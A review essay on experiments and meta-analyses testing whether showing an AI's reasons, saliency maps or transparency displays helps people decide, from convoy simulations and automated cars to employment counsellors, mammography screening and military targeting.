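In the first experiment, the group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least. On a scale from 12 to 84, trust averaged 58.6 with advice only, 54.4 with reasons, and 61.6 with reasons and ages. Operators also rated the version with reasons alone as the least usable. A developer who chose a display by these ratings would have rejected the version that led to the best decisions. In the second experiment, trust was about the same in all three groups.

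In the first experiment, overall workload did not differ significantly between the messages, whether measured by a standard questionnaire or from the operators' eyes. A short reason can therefore improve decisions without making the task noticeably harder.

### Plans for teams of unmanned vehicles

Studies in which an agent plans missions for several unmanned vehicles also found benefits from showing reasons. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), an agent recommended a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Participants worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At each level, the agent was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions.

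This set-up closely matches the theoretical case for showing an AI's reasons, because the operator has information the agent did not take into account. The alternative plan also gave people a starting point after they rejected the preferred one.

Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. But the higher levels of the transparency model include predictions as well as the agent's reasons, so we can't tell from the overall improvement how much the reasons contributed.

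*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 53 people defended a military base with a team of different unmanned vehicles. The agent was again right in five missions out of eight. Every version of the interface included the agent's reasons, and all but the least transparent added predictions. The experiment can therefore show whether predictions help people who already have the reasons, but not whether the reasons help.

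*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) summarizes research based on the transparency model, including work on IMPACT and another simulated agent, the Autonomous Squad Member. It reports that people's performance improved consistently as agents became more transparent, and that people considered transparent agents more trustworthy. Its conclusion does not extend to the convoy experiments, even though Wright and Chen worked on both projects. In the convoy task, one extra detail removed much of the benefit, and reasons did not help operators who could see the hazards on the detour.

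Information about uncertainty had mixed effects in this line of research:

- *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. Usability appeared to fall when the interface displayed uncertainty, but people performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface.
- Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also warn that displaying uncertainty may reduce usability and trust, although they conclude that transparency in general improves both.
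- *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that trust did not rise any further when the interface included uncertainty.

Lower trust may be appropriate for an agent that is wrong in three missions out of eight.

The agents' poor accuracy also limits how far these results apply to other systems. A more accurate AI is harder for a team to beat, so reasons that help people supervise an unreliable agent may not help them improve on a reliable one.

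### Showing the data instead of an explanation

In the convoy task, operators could see both the hazards on the map and RoboLeader's account of them. Srivastava and Feigh separated these two kinds of information more directly in a study of 180 people who planned landing sites with an AI's help. Some participants saw the environmental data the AI had used, and others saw explanations of its recommendations.

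People's final decisions agreed with the AI's recommendations about as often with one kind of display as with the other. But people who saw the data relied less on the AI when it was wrong and were better at locating its errors.

This result supports Fok and Weld's view that people benefit most from information that lets them check an answer. Someone who can see the terrain data can judge a landing site directly, without having to decide whether to believe an explanation. The result also suggests that the facts themselves may be the most useful part of a display of "what the AI considered".

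### What scripted reasons leave out

RoboLeader's designers wrote its reasons, so the reasons were guaranteed to be faithful, and a poor result cannot be attributed to an unfaithful explanation. An explanation computed from a trained network could omit the fog or give it the wrong weight, and an operator could not easily notice.

Even scripted reasons can contain errors. In one message that Wright prints, RoboLeader reports a roadblock in the area and then recommends a detour to avoid a possible bomb. In the first experiment, the message does not mention the bomb anywhere else. If the operators saw the message as printed, they received an incoherent reason in one of their 18 decisions.

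### What an automated car has detected

Automated cars can display information from their own systems, such as the objects they have detected or the path they plan to take. A segmentation display, for example, colours each part of the scene by how the car has classified it, so pedestrians, vehicles and road surface look different.

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested such displays in two online studies, reported in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*. One used a simulated drive with 32 participants, and the other used a video of a real road with 41. Colouring objects directly in the view of the road improved situation awareness, and mental workload remained low.

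These participants watched a drive and did not have to intervene. In the convoy experiment, better awareness of the surroundings went along with worse route decisions, so better awareness alone does not establish that passengers would take over at the right moments.

A larger online study by Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles*, compared displays of what the car had detected, what it expected other road users to do, and what it planned to do. The 216 participants rated the prediction displays worse than the others. When people disliked a display, they also judged the car to be less capable, so a display's design can affect people's opinion of the car even when the driving is the same. The study also found signs that people trusted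 automated cars too much.

Simulators in which people can take control provide more direct evidence about joint decisions. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) studied a car that could brake automatically and gave a spoken message first. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and preferred this message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

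This is one of the closest driving parallels to RoboLeader's reasons, because the message names what in the surroundings caused the car to act. It is also ambiguous in the same way, since "Obstacle ahead" both explains the car's behaviour and warns the driver about the road. A warning unconnected to the car's reasoning might have worked equally well.

*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) measured how 59 drivers took back control of a simulated automated car in snow. One of two groups saw a continuous display of the car's confidence in its ability to drive. Drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than drivers without it.

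Lower trust accompanied better supervision, as in the first convoy experiment. But the display showed only the car's confidence, not the snow-covered lane markings or other features that had reduced it. The study is therefore evidence that people can use a warning about when to take over, but it did not test whether seeing what the car had responded to would help them.

A display of detected objects could in principle provide such a warning. If it does not mark a pedestrian who is crossing the road, the passenger has a reason to brake. In a car whose planning software works only from a list of detected objects, the missing mark is stronger evidence that the car will not respond than a dark area on a saliency map, because the planner cannot respond to an object that is not on its list. In a car where a single network turns camera images into steering, the network might respond to the pedestrian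 even if a separate display does not mark them.

The reverse inference is weaker in both designs. A coloured outline around the pedestrian shows that the car has detected them, but the car may still wrongly predict where they are going or give them too little weight when it chooses its path. A missing outline, like a missing highlight on an X-ray, is also of limited use because the passenger can notice it only after seeing the pedestrian.

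## Studies of professionals deciding with AI

Professionals should be better at judging an AI's reasons than the volunteers in most experiments, because they do the job every day. But they also have firmer opinions, and a display that prompts them to act on those opinions helps only if the opinions are right.

### Employment counsellors and a factor they doubted

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there must assess whether each newly registered person is likely to become long-term unemployed, meaning involuntarily out of work for a year or more. The researchers trained a model to predict this. It gave counsellors a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, and they could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

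The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 in six job centres. In three of them, 77 counsellors saw only the score and the rating. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six factors behind the rating, chosen with the attribution method SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six factors that raised the predicted risk the most.

The study measured decision quality by how accurately the counsellor's final rating predicted long-term unemployment. A high rating counted as a prediction that the person would become long-term unemployed, and a medium or low rating as a prediction that they would not. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had.

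Wan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the list contains a factor that counsellors interpret differently from the model. They inferred counsellors' beliefs from the decisions of those who had no list. In that group, the model tended to rate college-educated people as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower those people's ratings. College education was the only factor on which the researchers identified a conflict.

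The main analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model had rated high risk. The table shows how much more or less accurate counsellors were with the list than without it, calculated by adding up the coefficients in the study's regressions.

| High-risk cases | College education not on the list | College education on the list |
|---|---|---|
| All | −3.5 points | −13.9 points |
| Counsellor kept the rating | −2.4 points | −7.3 points |
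| Counsellor changed the rating | +2.3 points | −19.2 points |

When college education was on the list, accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points more than in other cases (p < .001). Accuracy also fell by 3.5 points in the other cases (p < .05), so the list did not help with high-risk cases even where the researchers had found no conflict.

Most of the damage came from ratings that counsellors changed. Among counsellors without the list, the ratings they changed for these college-educated people were correct about 16 percentage points less often than the ratings they kept. With the list, the gap was about 28 points. The list seems to have made counsellors worse at choosing which of these ratings to change. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the list may also have affected which ratings they changed.

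Wan and colleagues think the list drew counsellors' attention to the factor they disagreed with and away from others that mattered. The experiment did not measure attention, and the results also fit a simpler explanation, that counsellors saw the model counted a degree as a risk, thought this was wrong, and overruled it. People are supposed to use such a display this way, but the counsellors' belief was apparently a poor guide to which high-risk ratings were wrong.

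The counsellors got little warning from how confident they felt. By the same kind of calculation, those who changed a rating when college education was on the list were only about 0.06 points less confident, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who changed such a rating without a list. Those who kept the rating were about 0.17 points more confident.

One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers assigned whole job centres to the two groups, and there were only six. The extra loss of 10.4 points is a difference between two kinds of case, so a general difference in skill between the centres cannot explain it. But a difference in graduates' job prospects between the two sets of centres could explain part of it. The follow-up period also included the Covid-19 pandemic, when counsellors' experience of who finds work may have been less reliable than usual. Wan and colleagues accept that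 in other circumstances professionals may have information the model lacks, and that disagreement could then improve decisions. They doubt that an organisation can tell in advance whether disagreement will help or harm.

They suggest telling counsellors why the model links a factor to a higher risk, and later telling them whether they or the model had been right. The counsellors in the experiment got no such feedback, which might have helped them learn when to trust their view of college education. Nobody has tested this in the employment service.

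### Explanations that people avoid or undervalue

The counsellors received the list whether they wanted it or not. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied what happens when people can choose. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default risk to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private US lender.

Some explanations revealed that the AI gave non-White or female borrowers worse ratings. Participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI, even though its recommendation would have made the most profit. Their decisions were worse if only repayments count, but better if race and sex should have no influence on a loan. The explanations served their purpose either way, because they let people act on their view of which factors are relevant.

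When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan considers this consistent with wilful ignorance, where people prefer not to learn something that would make a profitable choice uncomfortable. The avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations that would have improved their accuracy by adding to what they already knew. Chan attributes this to a failure to reason contingently, that is, to think through what they would do in each possible case. Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant has just found a steady job. An explanation is valuable because it might show that the AI's poor rating is based on the applicant's earlier unemployment, in which case the officer should overrule it.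 An officer who does not imagine this case in advance sees little reason to ask for the explanation.

This is a problem for displays that people have to open or request. Most laboratory experiments put the explanation on the screen for everyone, so they may overestimate how much people would use it at work. Chan's participants only played loan officers, and professionals who have to justify their decisions to a regulator may behave differently.

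### False alarms in medical images

Doctors reading images face a problem similar to the counsellors', because a highlighted area can look like a reason for a diagnosis. In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors reading eye images when disease was present but led to false diagnoses when it was absent. Müller describes the maps in this study as "helpful for some images but harmful for others".

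Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common the disease is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a map helps doctors find 5 more of every 100 diseased eyes but also leads them to diagnose disease in 2 more of every 100 healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, doctors would find 25 more cases and make 10 more false diagnoses. If only 5% have it, as might be true in a screening programme, they would find two or three more cases and make 19 more false diagnoses. A study that uses equal numbers of diseased and healthy images can therefore make a map look more useful than it would be in practice.

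### What the Swedish mammography trial can show

The strongest evidence that doctors do better when an AI flags findings comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Researchers have tested AI in randomised trials for both. The Swedish trial MASAI randomised 105,934 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

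The radiologists saw marked areas. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all examinations at each score, and that the score determined the next step.

| Examination | Radiologists | What they saw from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 to 7 | One | The score |
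| Score 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Score 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Control group | Two | Nothing |

Each mark had its own risk score. The researchers showed marks only on about the riskiest 30% of examinations because they worried that more would disturb the reading or increase false alarms. Radiologists first read the images without the marks, then turned the marks on at the end. But they knew the overall score from the start and had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

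Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, found that radiologists detected 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). With AI, they did 44.2% fewer readings, and the number of false alarms was not significantly higher.

The final results came two years after screening, when the researchers could count interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This difference was not significant, but it met the trial's main goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity,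 the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI. It follows from the number of cancers found at screening and the number of interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives as 82 and 93:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

control group: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The gain came mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later without AI, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the number of lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts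 did not increase. This makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless.

The trial is good evidence that the whole procedure works in a real screening programme. It cannot show what the marks contributed, because the two groups also differed in how many radiologists read each examination, whether they knew its risk score, and whether they had instructions to recall the riskiest cases. A radiologist who knows that an image is among the riskiest tenth will probably search it more carefully even without a mark.

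Another screening study suggests that AI can help without marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the examination went to a joint meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This method was superior to conventional reading. The AI improved the outcome by selecting examinations for another look, rather than by showing radiologists what it had responded to while they read.

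To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would have to keep the scores, the instructions and the number of readers the same, and show the marks for only half of the examinations. Recording each radiologist's verdict just before and just after the marks appear would also help. Sham marks in random places, like the random maps in some laboratory experiments, would be unethical with real patients, but researchers could use them on old mammograms with known outcomes.

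The marks also differ from the usual saliency maps because each one is a finding by the AI, not an estimate of what influenced its overall score. The AI's developers trained it partly on images in which the cancers had been outlined. A radiologist can directly examine the possible lesion that a mark points to, so the marks provide some of the help with checking that Fok and Weld consider necessary.

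### Approving military strikes

Some armed forces use AI systems that recommend targets, and critics fear that officers will approve whatever the system proposes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system.

Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). According to the essay, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The study found no sign that people deferred to the AI because it was a machine.

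When participants received more detailed information, the difference between the AI and the human officers disappeared. A reader's comment under Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike. If the comment is right, participants saw evidence about the target itself and could weigh it without knowing how the AI had used it. The effect could then come from the evidence, as in Srivastava and Feigh's study of landing sites, rather than from insight into the AI.

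The reported results cover which strikes people approved but not whether the targets were legitimate, so they don't show that greater acceptance of the AI's advice made decisions more accurate. Whether officers were wrong to be reluctant to follow the AI depends on whether its information was as good as theirs. According to the paper's abstract, the explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations, but these evaluations could still lead to wrong decisions.

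In targeting, even a real gain in accuracy could come with more wrongful strikes. Suppose an AI recommends 100 targets, 80 of them legitimate, and a display raises officers' approval rate from 50% to 70% for legitimate and illegitimate targets alike. Accuracy rises from 50% to 62% by the formula from Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, because officers reject fewer legitimate targets. But the number of wrongly approved strikes also rises, from 10 to 14. The formula counts a missed target and an unlawful strike as equal errors, which few people would accept. A study of targeting should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, as the convoy experiments did.

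Conditions in the experiments may also have been better than in war. People who know that researchers are watching may take more care. A passage of the paper quoted in another comment on Schneier's post mentions reports that many operators of Lavender, a targeting system used in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Shereshevsky also points to the number of decisions, comparing a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year with an AI that generates 50 in a day. An officer reviewing 50 targets a day has less time to read the source data for each.

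Other people may largely ignore the AI. The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments on battlefield decisions in which the AI's input had no detectable effect. The decision-makers seemed confident enough in their own perceptions. Explaining the AI's reasons would probably change little for people who don't use its advice.

### Trust and responsibility

Explanations can also affect whom people hold responsible for a decision, which matters in jobs where someone is accountable for the result. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied this in an online experiment with 200 non-professionals, who classified prices with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw which features had influenced the advice.

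The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first judgment to follow wrong advice from the AI. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent made this mistake less often, other things being equal. But those people also trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both were associated with more such mistakes. The explanations had no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong first judgment by following good advice.

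This would help explain why average effects are often small, since an explanation could make people more critical and more trusting at the same time. But the evidence is indirect, because the experiment randomised who saw explanations, not how much people trusted the AI or held it responsible. People inclined to trust it may have differed in other ways. Doctors and officers may also be less willing than online participants to pass responsibility to a machine, because their profession or the law holds them accountable.

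### Developers looking for faults

AI developers use saliency maps differently, to find faults in a model before other people rely on it. Balayn and colleagues interviewed developers about this use, and Müller cites their 2022 study as evidence that people can misinterpret how relevant a highlighted feature is.

A developer can recover from such a mistake more easily than a radiologist or an officer. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a caption can remove the caption from a thousand images and see what changes. A wrong guess wastes only the time the test takes. Greydanus and colleagues worked this way when a map of a Ms. Pac-Man agent led them to check the game's rewards. A map that looks sensible is more dangerous for a developer, who then has no reason to run the test that would have revealed the fault.

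## What systematic reviews find when the studies are put together

Saliency maps have a better record of helping people find faults in an AI than of helping them make decisions about an image. Müller bases this conclusion on a comparison of 68 user studies from 52 publications. Each study had to measure how well people performed, not just opinions such as trust. It also had to use maps from a real neural network, rather than simulated explanations, and the network had to classify images or do something similar, such as answer questions about a picture. Müller excluded studies of text or video but set no minimum standard of quality, so a study with very few participants or no statistical test could qualify.

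### Counting benefits, null effects and costs

In 47 of the 68 studies, researchers compared maps with a condition that had no explanation.

| Result found somewhere in the study | Share of the 47 studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 55.3% | 26 |
| No effect | 70.2% | 33 |
| Cost | 29.8% | 14 |

The shares add up to 155% because many studies had more than one result. If a map made people more accurate but slower, and made no difference for one type of image, the study counts once in each row. The table therefore doesn't mean that maps help 55% of the time. A large benefit in every condition counts the same as a small benefit in one of six, so Müller warns against reading much into the percentages.

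Some of the benefits also came from easy comparisons. In simple image classification, for example, the two studies that found a benefit compared people's performance with random guessing or with randomly chosen parts of the image.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its output, maps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. When it was right, the maps in these studies made no difference or made people perform worse. One explanation for the benefit is that people expect the same images to be easy for an AI as for them, and a map can show them that the AI used the wrong part of the image.

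Müller finds the opposite in tasks about the world, such as making a diagnosis, where maps helped only when the AI was right. A map can direct people to the part of the image that matters when the AI's answer is correct, but can mislead them when it is wrong. This is a poor result for joint decisions because the maps may help people accept right advice but do not help them reject wrong advice.

However, the evidence for this half of the pattern is limited. Müller cites five publications for it, but only the study of doctors reading eye images had people make decisions with an AI's advice. Two others used maps to teach people to tell similar categories apart. In the remaining two, people predicted an AI's output, which Müller elsewhere classifies as a task about the AI.

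Studies of agreement provide better support. Müller lists five publications in which maps made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate. In one of these, by Cau and colleagues, maps increased agreement when the AI's confidence was low and reduced it when confidence was high.

### Which tasks suit a map

Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict a classifier's output in all three of their experiments, but maps helped in only two. Tasks that look the same can require different things of people, so Müller grouped the studies by what people had to work out.

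| What people had to do | Did maps help? |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or fault in the AI | Usually |
| Learn how the AI correctly separates two similar classes, such as two types of leaf | Yes, in two publications |
| Learn to separate similar categories themselves, with maps as feedback during training | Yes, in two publications |
| Work out why the AI confuses two similar classes, such as two species of fox | No |
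| Classify everyday objects | No convincing evidence |
| Classify unfamiliar birds or dogs, or images from their own profession | Rarely |

Maps helped when people only needed to know where the AI was looking. For example, maps revealed that the wolf classifier relied on snow. But when an AI confuses two kinds of fox, it may look at the same part of the animal whether its answer is right or wrong, so the maps for both cases are nearly identical.

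Maps had limits even when people used them to look for faults. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a faulty AI for sale, but they did not fully reject it. The maps helped them judge an AI that relied on an incidental feature of its training images, but not one with mislabelled training data or partly reset weights. Some developers stopped looking for further faults once a few maps had suggested an obvious one.

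Maps might also help people search an image for something small, such as a weapon in a suitcase. Earlier research on visual cues found that correct highlights help with such searches and wrong ones hinder them. Müller could not check whether this holds for saliency maps, because the available studies added the map and the AI's advice together. The marks in the Swedish mammography trial present the same problem.

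### Better maps and additional information

The accuracy of the maps had surprisingly little influence on how much they helped. Badly placed highlights often did no measurable harm, as in Chu and colleagues' experiment with ages. In another study, well-placed highlights made people agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Müller suggests that the quality of a map cannot matter much when people do not need to know where to look. In a simulated quality inspection, where they did need to know, misplaced highlights made people perform worse than with no explanation.

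The choice of attribution method affected the results in 53% of the studies, but this doesn't show that it matters more than other factors. Researchers varied the method in 79% of the studies, far more often than anything else, so they had more opportunities to find an effect.

Information about what the AI had detected at the highlighted place helped more consistently. Six publications combined maps with such information, for instance by showing other images that contained a similar feature. In all six, the combination worked better than a map alone. This supports the argument that location alone is often too little information.

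Plain maps did worse than an extended map or another kind of explanation in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them. Researchers often run such comparisons to demonstrate their own methods, so Müller cautions that neutral comparisons might favour the alternatives less.

### Why agent transparency has a better record

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on interfaces that show operators how an automated agent works. About half had a military setting, and others involved aircraft, cars or a nuclear plant. Overall, the results tended to favour these interfaces.

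The results were clearest in the six experiments where people responded to an agent's proposals. In three of them, greater transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, which raises both *r* and *v*. None of the 17 experiments found that transparency made decisions less accurate, and only two found that it increased workload. The benefits were less clear in the six experiments where people only monitored an agent, partly because most of these did not measure performance.

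Differences in the tasks may explain some of the contrast with saliency maps. Operators often had to check a proposed plan against known requirements, such as fuel use or travel time, and a display of the agent's reasons could make that check easier. Someone judging a photograph of an unfamiliar bird has no such list, and highlighting part of the image does not provide one.

The displays also contained more than a saliency map, which shows only estimated locations. Depending on the experiment, operators saw the agent's goals, reasons, predictions or uncertainty, often in words or symbols chosen by a designer.

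All 17 experiments compared less transparency with more, usually by adding several types of information in steps, so people who saw the most transparent version could have benefited from extra facts about the situation. In a typical saliency-map study, by contrast, both groups see the same image, and the map adds no such facts.

More information did not always help, however. Nuclear operators did better when the information was built into their usual displays or announced aloud, but they detected fewer problems when separate displays showed the activities of an agent that ran the whole plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues also do not describe the convoy task. Including its two experiments would have made the trend less uniform, because adding the age of each report undid much of the benefit of showing reasons.

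### Two meta-analyses of transparency that disagree

A meta-analysis goes further than counting studies by combining the sizes of their effects. The usual measure of effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which shows how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Transparency also made people depend on the automation more. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found little evidence that transparency helps in general. Of 46 eligible experiments, 30 measured task performance. To avoid pooling very different displays, Rajabiyazdi grouped experiments by whether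 they added one type of information, two, or more. One of the resulting analyses combined ten experiments, and Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that they do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average.

The evidence is broad, which may explain much of the disagreement. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies and counted several things as transparency, including the raw data behind the advice, confidence ratings and instructions about how the algorithm works. Raw data let people check an answer directly, as in Srivastava and Feigh's study of landing sites. People can also become more accurate just by depending more on automation that is usually right.

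The comparisons in Rajabiyazdi's analysis are more carefully chosen, but ten experiments are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed study quality or the risk of publication bias, which arises when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. Neither analysis isolates the effect of showing which factors an agent considered.

### People and AI compared with either alone

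Schemmer and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of all kinds of explanation. According to Müller's summary, they found that people did better with an AI and its explanations than with no help, but they found no benefit over the AI's advice without explanations. Few of the included studies involved classifying images, so the review provides little evidence about saliency maps in particular.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. It compared teams of people and AI with people alone, and also with either people or AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, with a largely new set of studies.

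| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes against people alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Effect sizes against the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

All four averages differ significantly from zero. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the teams in the 2024 analysis would have scored 6.4 points higher than people alone, but 2.3 points lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Complementarity was therefore not the usual result in either analysis, although individual experiments varied greatly. Using the better of two measured scores also makes the benchmark slightly too high, because chance sometimes raises one of them.

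The 2024 analysis found that teams did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, for example, people alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

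The accuracy formula suggests another reason. When the AI is more accurate, it is harder to make up for each piece of correct advice that people reject.

### Did explanations make a difference?

In the 2024 analysis, teams did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answers or showed its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. Their comparison is mostly between experiments that also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the explanation.

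*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and suggests that the overall average hides an important difference between experiments with and without feedback. Explanations were associated with better results than either partner achieved alone when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they did not. A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. The counsellors who overruled the AI about college education had no chance to learn this. But the link is tentative, because few experiments have varied explanations and feedback independently.

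In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = .002). People also improve on their unaided performance when they simply accept more good advice, so this result does not show that explanations help them catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and describe these results as exploratory. They do not report a similar association when the team is compared with the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better. Explanations from generative AI are also often written arguments rather than heat maps.

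The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Some explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, which is appropriate if it leads them to reject that advice.

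### How good the evidence is

A review cannot correct weaknesses that most of its studies share. Only about 53% of the studies in Müller's review reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. About half of the publications were about a new technical method and added a user study, so the researchers may have had little training in running experiments with people.

Small samples make the many null results hard to interpret. An experiment with two groups of 20 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is larger than most displays could be expected to produce. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations equally reliably would take almost 400 people in each group. Many studies that found "no effect" could therefore have missed a useful one. Small studies can also exaggerate benefits when researchers publish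 mainly the favourable results. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, although another test found no sign of missing studies.

Another source of error in that analysis is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second AI model from another company agreed with 83% of a sample of decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong averages or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers' own checks were small. When they removed outlying experiments, the teams' shortfall against the better partner shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant.

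This research also relies mostly on laypeople. Of the 17 experiments that Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used people without expertise in the task. Four used people the review counts as experts, but in two of these they were ordinary car drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The choice of participants may matter, since people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than others did in the 2026 analysis.

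Most experiments also reveal little about what happens after people have used a display for a while. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change how they use the advice as they gain experience. Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of such help into two parts:

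total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in results when someone first gets the help. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before. In an invented example, a map might raise new users' accuracy by 3 points, and growing carelessness might then lower it by 5 points as they gain experience. The total effect would be a loss of 2 points, but an experiment with new users would measure only the gain. The reverse could happen if people gradually learned which maps to distrust.

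Sequential decisions, where one choice affects the next, are rarer still in the research on saliency maps. Müller's review excluded video and interactive games, so it covers people judging separate images, not people supervising an agent as it acts. An operator who wrongly overrules an agent may put it in a situation it would never have reached by itself, and its next recommendation has to start from there. Averages over separate images cannot show whether a saliency map would help in such a situation.
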